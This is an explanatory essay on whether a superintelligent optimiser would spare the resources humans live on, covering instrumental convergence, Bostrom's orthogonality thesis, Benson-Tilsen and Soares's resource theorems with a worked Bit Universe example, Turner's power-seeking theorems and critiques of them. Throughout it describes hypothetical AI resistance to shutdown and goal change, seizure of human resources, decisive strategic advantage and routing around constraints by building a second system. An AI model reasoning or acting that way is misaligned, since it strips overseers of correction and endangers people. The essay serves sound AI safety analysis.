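# Would a "safe" superintelligent optimiser leave humans anything to live on?

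## The question, and the test put to each design

Superintelligence usually means a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific research and social skills. Several companies are trying to build one, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about how to make such a machine safe. Some would give it human values, or have it learn them from what people do. Others would limit its goals, penalise it for changing the world, or make sure it accepts correction and shutdown. A few expect it would spare humans anyway, because doing so would take so few of its resources.

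All these proposals respond to a worry about resources, meaning anything that widens what an agent can do, such as energy, matter, land, computing power or money. More resources help with almost any task, and humans need the same resources to live. A machine that was good enough at its task, and whose task counted nothing else, could therefore take what people need to stay alive without bearing them any ill will. It might also harm them without taking anything from them directly, since machinery on a planetary scale gives off heat that could ruin crops even if people kept their farmland.

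Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, once illustrated the point with a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and this bears on how often prime numbers occur. The machine works out that the computers it has may not be enough. The Earth holds plenty of material for building more, and nothing in the task counts against using it, so the machine converts the planet into more of them. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, extends the conversion to the whole solar system and names Minsky only as the possible source.

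In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Nothing like Minsky's scenario happened during the work. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the result to a mathematician's careful prompting of an unreleased model.

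Minsky's story describes what would happen if a system ranked every plan open to it, including seizing the planet, by the chance of a proof, and had the power to carry out the winning plan. In November a mathematician directed the work and the available computing was enough, so the episode neither refutes the worry nor supports it. It does undercut one premise of the example, that this particular theorem would need more machinery than people had. But many goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, have no end point, and no amount of machinery is enough for them.

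Some commentators draw a lesson about timing instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky takes the proof as a warning sign because the methods behind it should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that such ability does not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. The two views differ on how soon a system strong enough for Minsky's story might exist, but neither settles what such a system would do.

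### From a chess robot to paperclips

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the illustration into a general argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. He lists several "drives", tendencies that he says any sufficiently advanced system will show unless its designers counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture on the paper, applies them to a chess-playing robot. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so every plan that ends in shutdown scores badly and the robot will act to prevent it. It also has reason to protect its goal from change, because a future version with a different goal might not play at all. And it has reason to gather space, time, free energy and matter, regardless of who gets hurt, because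 almost every goal is easier to reach with more of them.

Why suppose that an advanced system would calculate like this? Omohundro leans on a result from economics. Take an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy on every leg and never ending up better off by its own lights. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent escapes losses of this kind only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, it picks the plan *a* that makes

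Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the plan, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. Omohundro thinks that a system able to rewrite itself would hunt down its own inconsistencies and so approach this ideal. Whether real agents do is a matter of dispute.

An optimiser here is a system that chooses the available plan that scores highest on its goal. The formula shows how such a system can kill people through neglect. If U does not depend on the state of the world's farmland, a plan that ruins all of it and wins one extra game of chess scores higher than an otherwise identical plan that does neither. The ruined farmland is a side effect, a change to the world that the goal neither rewards nor penalises.

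The chess robot can also fail in a way that is easy to confuse with the neglect of farmland. If it keeps a count of its wins in memory, and its designers write the goal as "make this count as large as possible", it can raise the number without playing chess. The number is then a proxy, meaning the goal a system actually has as opposed to what its designers want. Omohundro points out that this problem goes away if the designers state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, which here means winning real games. This fix doesn't protect the farmland, because a robot with that goal would still use more matter and energy to play more chess.

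By then Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had supplied the example that made the idea famous. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagines well-meaning programmers who build a superintelligence but make a mistake in its goal system, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference article, paperclips suit the example because hardly anyone would really build such a machine, and because they carry none of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war. Readers can therefore see the structure of the problem without taking sides over the goal.

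Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the general reasoning as two theses. Both rely on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because skill at finding means can serve any end. Bostrom has no difficulty imagining an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

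Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the thesis to mean only prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is his reply to a common first reaction, that a machine clever enough to take over the planet would surely see that starving people for paperclips is monstrous. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The reply works, though partly because it defines intelligence narrowly, and it shows only that a superintelligence could have an alien goal, not that it probably will. Bostrom's 2003 paper finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest aim is to serve humanity. In his view, alien goals are more likely because designers would find a simple goal like counting sand easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

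The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals improve the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include acquiring resources, self-preservation and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Bostrom is wary of calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals. The thesis is appealing because it lets us predict some of a system's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its purpose. However, "many" and "a wide range" are vague, and critics have questioned how many real agents they cover.

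How much this matters to humans depends on how powerful the machine is. A machine no stronger than a company has to buy its electricity, and people can cut off the supply. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might instead be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it, whether by killing other agents, persuading them or blocking their interference. Bostrom later called this position a decisive strategic advantage. A system that holds one can take things by force with almost no effort, and human resistance no longer protects human supplies. Only the content of the system's goal or some constraint on its choices could then protect them.

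### Three outcomes

People who ask whether a superintelligence would be "safe" often fail to distinguish three outcomes. Humans might die because the machine uses up or spoils what keeps them alive. They might survive on a small share of the world's resources, with enough food, energy and living space to carry on, while the machine uses the rest for its purposes. Or they might keep control of their resources, so that they decide what to do with land, sunlight and minerals and can take back whatever they have lent to machines.

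An allotment could be generous. Bostrom argues that if the benefits of superintelligence are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, so it matters less how large each share is than that everybody gets one. His argument assumes a philanthropic machine that hands out the shares on purpose. Without that assumption, even a comfortable allotment may be precarious, because people who live on what a machine happens to leave them cannot enlarge their share or stop it from shrinking once the machine finds a better use for the material. Even very well-fed people could end up in the "false utopia" that Bostrom warns of in the same paper, a state of affairs that people would now judge desirable but in which they would have permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

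An argument for one of these results seldom supports the next. If someone showed that a superintelligence would keep a few thousand people alive, perhaps as specimens, that would be a reason to doubt total extinction, but not a reason to expect the other eight billion people to survive.

### Four questions

Which of the three a design would lead to depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the design's goal or constraint refer to what humans live on?
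2. What happens, under strong optimisation, to whatever it does not refer to?
3. What must be true of the humans or the builders for the design to work?
4. Could anyone check that before the system runs?

The paperclip machine fails the test because its goal refers only to paperclips. Other designs do refer to human needs, either directly, as with a rule against altering the atmosphere, or indirectly. A goal of satisfying human preferences, for example, covers the atmosphere as long as people's preferences do. These references matter because, in a simple formal model, powerful agents leave humans alone only if their goals place value on the state of the regions that humans occupy. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises this result.

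Strong optimisation means a search wide and capable enough to find trades no ordinary agent would think of. A badly run paperclip factory leaves the oceans alone because it has no way of using them, whereas a superintelligence would leave them alone only if doing so scored best. Constraints have the same problem as goals. Omohundro expects that a system forbidden to modify its own code would build a second system to do the modified computations instead, since the prohibition blocks only one route to the result.

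Every design also depends on people. Bostrom observes that one can predict a machine's behaviour from its designers' intentions only if they can engineer the goal they have in mind, and orthogonality gives no assurance that this is easy. Some designs need users whose behaviour reveals what they want, and others need an operator who reaches the switch in time. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also raises the risk that the builders of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves, in which case most of humanity could go without even if the machine worked exactly as intended.

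The check has to come before the machine starts. With most technology, people find faults in use and repair them. The paperclip machine would resist any change to its goal, and if it had no rival it would succeed, so nobody could fix a fault discovered after the start. Good behaviour early on would not show that the design was safe either, because a system too weak to seize the world's resources leaves them alone whatever its goal.

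## An optimiser that is indifferent to humans

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in ordinary prose, which gives a sceptic little to check line by line. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned their argument into a small mathematical model, which is the basis for the result that MIRI announced. They aimed it partly at people who expect a superintelligence to leave humans alone, either because space is so large or because cooperation benefits it. They admit the theorems are easy to prove and will look trivial to anyone Omohundro has already convinced. The model is still useful because it makes every assumption behind the conclusion explicit.

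Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare proving things about a machine far cleverer than its makers to playing against a very strong chess program. The human player cannot guess the program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win. Similarly, their theorems address whether a superintelligence would get resources out of a place, not how it would do so.

### Regions, resources and scores

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent chooses an action *a*ᵢ for it. The region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The model contains no chance events, and the agent knows all the rules. One region, *h*, is the human region, whose state and resources keep humans alive.

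The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, though it can always do nothing. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones. Returned and new resources join the unspent ones in the pool, and the agent can use them in any region at the next step. The regions affect each other only through this pool.

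Resources in the model can include technology as well as substances. A machine that turns ore into steel is a resource because it makes new actions possible. Whatever the agent needs for space travel is also a resource if the agent cannot affect distant regions without it.

Each region has a score that depends on its final state, and the agent's utility is the sum:

U = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

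A strategy lists every action and allocation from the first step to the last. It is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action when the time comes. The agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest U, and if several tie, it may follow any of them.

An agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ(*s*) = Uᵢ(*s*′) for every pair of states *s* and *s*′. A forest and a car park in that region then add the same amount to the agent's total utility, so its only reason to act there is to get resources for use somewhere else.

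In the theorems, *R*ᵢ denotes the resources the agent allocates to region *i* at a given step, and *Y*ᵢ denotes the resources it gets back.

- A **null action** yields nothing new: *Y*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ᵢ.
- An action **preserves resources** if everything comes back: *Y*ᵢ ⊇ *R*ᵢ.
- A **cheap lunch** is a series of actions in one region that all preserve resources, with at least one that is not null.
- A **free lunch** is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

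Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because panels take energy to make and later return it. But their definition requires every single action to return what went into it, so the panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to include both making them and recovering the energy.

### What the theorems establish

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it needs only resources that the strategy leaves spare in the other regions.

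**Theorem 1.** Suppose that the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and that a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

If an optimal strategy gets nothing new out of region *i*, adding the cheap lunch to it gives a new strategy that does exactly as well. The lunch uses spare resources and returns them, so everything elsewhere goes ahead as before. It also changes the state of region *i* without changing the region's score.

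This result is weak, since the agent might still follow the strategy that leaves the region alone. But it makes safety hard to guarantee. Ruling out extraction this way would require showing that no possible series of actions in the region is a cheap lunch for any optimal strategy. This is impossible if the region offers a free lunch, because a free lunch is compatible with every strategy.

**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach outside region *i* without taking any resources from it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for some plan *b* in the other regions without competing with *b* for resources. If U(*b*) > *u*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

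In the proof, region *i* contributes the same score, *c*, whatever happens to it. If the agent takes the cheap lunch and carries out *b*, its total score is U(*b*) + *c*. If it takes nothing new from region *i*, it scores at most *u* outside the region, for a total of at most *u* + *c*. Since U(*b*) is greater than *u*, no strategy that leaves the region's resources alone can be optimal.

The theorem holds however small the gain, even if region *i* would improve the agent's total by only one part in a trillion. But it guarantees only one resource-producing action, and a single solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy it. One can get from there to a stripped planet by drawing the regions smaller. If every square kilometre of the Earth is a separate region, Theorem 2 covers each one whose yield would still raise the agent's score after the agent had taken everything it could from all the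 others.

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that is not indifferent. Let Δᵢ be the largest difference between the scores of any two states of region *i*, which measures the most the agent could care about what happens there. If U(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region *i*. The proof is the same except that it allows for the worst case, in which taking the resources moves the region from its best state to its worst. An agent that cares about the region will therefore still act there unless Δᵢ is at least as large as what it could gain elsewhere from the region's resources.

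### The Bit Universe by hand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of symbols, and each symbol is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the symbol into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. A region's score is the number of 1s in it, multiplied by a weight for how much the agent cares about that region.

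One example has two regions of four bits and an agent that starts with no energy. Region *g* is 0000 and has weight 1. The human region *h* is 1010, and the people who live there prefer that state.

If the agent never touches *h*, it has to burn one bit of *g* to change another. At the end, *g* contains two 1s and two Xs, so *u* = 2.

Suppose first that *h* has weight 0. The agent burns all four of its bits and uses the energy to turn *g* into 1111, for a total of 4. Burning a bit is a free lunch, and 4 is more than 2, so Theorem 2 applies. In this case the agent takes everything the region has.

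If *h* instead has a weight of 0.25, its 1s are worth something to the agent, so burning them counts as a loss. The agent could burn only the 0s, which would let it get three 1s in *g* and a total of 3.5. But it burns all of *h*, because that gives 4. Four 1s in *h* would be worth 1, so Δₕ = 1. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, the agent will take something, by Theorem 3.

With a weight of 2, each 1 in *h* is worth two 1s in *g*, and the flow of energy reverses. The agent burns three bits of *g* for three units of energy. It spends two on turning *h* into 1111 and the third on changing the last bit of *g* to a 1, for a total of 8 + 1 = 9.

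| Weight of *h* | Final *g* | Final *h* | Total | Best total without touching *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | XXX1 | 1111 | 9 | 6 |

At weight 2 the agent takes no resources from the human region. It adds resources to it, but the pattern people wanted, 1010, still disappears because the agent's score counts only 1s. Changing the weight would not save the pattern. If the weight is above zero and *h* contains two 0s, the agent can always do better by burning one of them and using the energy to change the other.

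We cannot tell from a row of four bits whether people would survive in a region that had become 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a real agent of this kind would be unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's own, and the agent pushes the world to an extreme. The Bit Universe illustrates the push to an extreme, but the independence of human preferences is an extra assumption. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems do not clearly support this assumption.

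### Plenty of energy elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that humans have nothing to fear, because they and the machines will not want the same places. Humans, he says, can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave the Earth for good, as most of humanity once left the East African Rift Valley. The comparison does little to support his argument, because people who spread to other continents did not leave Africa empty, and humans now use both.

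Tipler's argument holds in a version of the Bit Universe where the weight of *h* is set back to 0 and a third region, *k*, with four bits and weight 0, stands for the asteroid belt. The agent can now burn *k* instead of *h*, turn *g* into 1111 and reach its maximum of 4. Burning *h* would also give 4, so the two plans tie. Only Theorem 1 applies, and even a slight disadvantage to burning *h* would make the agent leave it alone.

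His argument fails once the agent has more to do. If we add a fourth region that starts at 0000 and has weight 1, like *g*, there are eight 0s to change but only four units of energy in the asteroid belt. If the agent spares *h*, it has to burn some of the bits it would like to change, and it gets at most 6. If it burns *h* as well, it gets 8, so it still burns *h* despite the extra energy from the asteroids. Abundance protects humans only if the agent runs out of uses for energy, which would never happen with a goal like calculating more digits of pi.

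An agent like that can take both the Earth's resources and the rest of the universe's, so it doesn't need to compare them. It has reason to take the Earth's if they are worth more than the resources needed to collect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think they clearly are. An average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries living matter with about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They add that humans, with much poorer tools, have long drawn a surplus from the same land.

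They take their figures from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of whether tiny self-copying robots could consume the biosphere. Freitas estimates about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, at 10⁷ joules per kilogram, and assumes sunlight of at most 400 watts per square metre over an eight-hour day. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as ten sunny days provide, and the agent can burn it only once. Over a year, the same ground could receive more than thirty times as much energy from the Sun. People would starve either way, but a machine with years to run would gain much more energy by covering fields with solar panels than by burning what grows in them.

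These amounts are tiny by astronomical standards. Freitas estimates the mass of all living matter on Earth at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At the same energy density, that mass contains 5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison for sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. People give away such sums only for things they care about, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that does not care about humans.

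Soares added a reason unrelated to energy in a later LessWrong post, *But why would the AI kill us?* People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the first would find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against a rival. A commenter on the post estimated that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources, so little that an agent with even a slight preference for keeping humans alive would do so. For an agent with no such preference, Theorem 2 applies however small the gain is.

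The argument is weaker on how much effort collecting the resources would take, because that depends on whether people can fight back. Freitas expected that vigilant monitoring would detect his robots early enough for defenders to stop them. The robots would give off a great deal of heat, and those slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. But he was not writing about a superintelligence that could plan around the defenders. Human resistance would add almost nothing to the effort required of an agent with a decisive strategic advantage.

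### Trade and ethics

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who both wrote about machine ethics in the 2000s, expected powerful machines to behave well out of self-interest. Cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, so by Omohundro's reasoning an advanced system should pursue them too. Waser called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning that intelligent systems would tend towards it wherever they started.

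Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the premise, and in their model an agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. They think Waser's expectation is reasonable for a machine that is not much more powerful than the whole human race. A much more powerful agent might gain far more by rearranging the human region, such as by covering it with robotic laboratories, than people could ever offer in exchange.

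*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, another LessWrong post, gives an example that compares what an AI could gain by trading with a human and by taking the human's energy. The human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Economists call this comparative advantage, where even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used to make one. Taking that energy would gain it a thousand times as much as the 10 joules it saves by trading.

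The post also explains that countries do not usually reason this way because much of a country's wealth lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and then have to rebuild. This suggests that Hall and Waser would be right while humans can do things that the machine cannot do for itself, but that trade would offer little protection once the machine has more use for humans' land and sunlight than for their work.

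Even without theft, trade may not keep people alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but doesn't guarantee that the job will pay enough to live on. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but their numbers fell.

### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several ways the model is unrealistic. The agent always finds the best strategy, which would take an impossible amount of computation in any real environment. A real system relies on approximations and might never discover how to strip a region for more resources than it uses in the process. They argue that a powerful enough approximation would do what the ideal agent does if it could work out how, but they say the model can't be used to predict when a particular limited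 system would start to do so.

The model also treats regions as too separate. Events in *g* can affect *h* only through the agent's pool of resources. Real regions can affect each other in other ways, which mostly makes matters worse for humans. Soares gives the example of a machine that encloses the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the biosphere without touching it.

Finally, the model places the agent outside the world it acts on. No region contains its hardware, so nobody can damage it, switch it off or rewrite it unless the modeller adds a special rule, for example that the agent can do nothing more once a certain region enters a certain state. Humans and rival machines have no strategies of their own. They appear only in the rules for how a region changes, and the model assumes that the agent can predict the result. These simplifications may not matter much if the machine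 is overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else, but they make the model a poor guide to a contest between near equals.

The theorems also don't cover how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Soares now holds a much stronger view than the 2016 model could support. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, describes an AI that consumes the Earth for its resources as the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI. To reach that conclusion from Theorem 2, one also has to believe that the machine will maximise something, be strong enough to take what it likes, and have a goal that gives little or no weight to the human region.

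### Two ways out

Because the theorems depend on these conditions, Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid their conclusion. One is not to build powerful autonomous agents that maximise a utility function or come close to doing so. Research on this approach goes by names such as "limited optimisation" and "domesticity". In an early version of the idea, Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent should accept any plan that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this alone would be safe, since a plan to build a second, more powerful agent to do the job would also score above the threshold. MIRI includes work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resistance, in the same category.

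The other is to keep the maximiser and give it a goal that rewards the right things in the human region. Soares has argued elsewhere for combining the two. He and Benson-Tilsen consider it untenable to build a powerful agent, let it have large effects on the world by itself, and give it a goal that captures only some of what humans value.

In the Bit Universe the right goal is easy to write down. The designers could replace the count of 1s in *h* with a bonus that the agent gets if *h* ends as exactly 1010. Any bonus above 2 would be enough, because the agent would then score more than 4 with two 1s in *g* plus the bonus, but only 4 by taking the 1s from *h*. The designers would have to know the pattern, though, and the real human region is much longer than four bits.

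## Whether the argument applies to real agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an optimiser would do to a region it was indifferent to. Their theorems do not show how many of the agents that people might build would seek resources or control. Bostrom had expected agents with a wide range of goals to do so, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make that expectation precise enough to prove. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with numerical rewards.

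### Counting the goals that favour power

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and that action. A reward function R assigns every state a reward, which the agent collects whenever it is there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy for R maximises the expected total discounted reward. V(*s*) is that maximum when the agent starts from state *s*.

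Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

E stands for the average. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

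Turner explained the idea with a small game in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The agent can eat candy or wait, and waiting lets it then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays permanently in whichever of these three states it picks. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has taken the candy can expect 1/2 per step, while one that has waited can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, so waiting gives it more power. If the agent cares mostly about the distant future, waiting is also the best choice for two-thirds of reward functions, because two of the three final states can be reached only by waiting. If it cares only about the next step, waiting is best for half of reward functions.

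The theorems rest on a symmetry argument and do not need random rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
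|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying alive is the best choice in four of the six ways to assign the three scores to death, the apple and the cherry, and the same is true for any three different numbers. If death has the highest score, swapping its score with the apple's gives one assignment in which staying alive is better, and swapping it with the cherry's gives another.

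The general theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*, that lead to separate parts of the environment. Each policy produces a pattern of visits to the states there. Suppose that swapping the names of some states turns every pattern available after *b* into one available after *a*, so that *a* offers at least as many options. Then, for any rewards the designers set and any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour *a* as favour *b*.

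Designers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many rearrangements of a goal favour ending up in another state as favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that if *n* different swaps turn every goal that favours shutdown into separate goals that favour survival, then at least *n* times as many goals favour survival as favour shutdown.

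Although an agent with more power can do more of what it likes, this is not true by definition, and there are exceptions. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because for those goals the more powerful state is a detour.

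We can conclude much less about the human region from Turner and colleagues' theorems than from those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The former are more general because they do not assume that goals depend on resources, but they do not model farmland or people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a long view tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

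### From optimal policies to trained systems

The original theorems cover only optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only some of the relevant facts. They expect their conclusions to carry over, but they state that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

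Turner has since become much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post saying its narrow technical claims were correct but calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint is that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, rewards adjust the numbers inside a network, which shapes how the system behaves. They do not necessarily give it the goal of getting more reward, so one cannot infer a trained system's goal from its reward function.

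Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They require only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Picking outcomes at random meets this condition, but always walking into the ghost does not. They also speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because developers want general systems they can direct to many tasks.

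This brings the mathematics closer to real training, but it still counts settings and does not show which ones developers will choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, reports that the existing proofs and measurements cover optimal policies, learned goals under particular assumptions about training, and small simulated grids. It concludes that whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost is still an open empirical question.

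### From useful to pursued

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier point. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
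- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that no leading defence establishes it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a machine would have no comparable concern, or too little to matter.

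His objection to the symmetry argument is that rearranging an agent's values does not show how the agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if a machine learned its values from reasonably good training, it would not be by luck that it avoided the harmful rearrangements.

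Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals, so developers could make most agents harmless by offering them one. Defenders of the theorem might reply that a clever agent would recognise these states as much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, so it can't be the reason agents would avoid shutdown either.

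This is a strong objection to counting, but it gives no way to stop a machine that already wants paperclips. That machine would stay out of Dreamland because entering would gain it no paperclips. The objection also doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, because they start from one agent with one fixed goal and count nothing. In his earlier paper, Thorstad allows that a premise like theirs, if true, might establish catastrophic goal pursuit. He objects that it would do so without relying on instrumental convergence, and would add little to familiar debates about which trade-offs an agent should make.

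The same paper describes a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists assume a machine is intelligent enough to defeat humanity but model it with tools too crude to represent the reasons against doing so. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a partial reply, since a machine could understand those reasons without acting on them. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but asks for an argument that it is likely.

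Thorstad has some evidence that AI systems can understand what an instruction is meant to achieve. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm. The answer counts against older stories in which a machine takes a badly worded instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine would do if it had the power to act, since a system can describe acceptable behaviour without being disposed to behave that way.

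### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligence whose goals nobody can predict. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that its desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what it would be likely to choose if it were perfectly rational. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either one, because for every set of desires that favours gathering resources, a mirror-image set favours leaving them alone.

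That result is easy to over-read. An early step can be a good bet because many plans begin with it, even if no single plan has an advantage over its rivals. In Turner's game, waiting for chocolate beats taking candy for half of all goals, and so does waiting for a hug, but waiting is the best first step for two-thirds of goals because it can lead to either.

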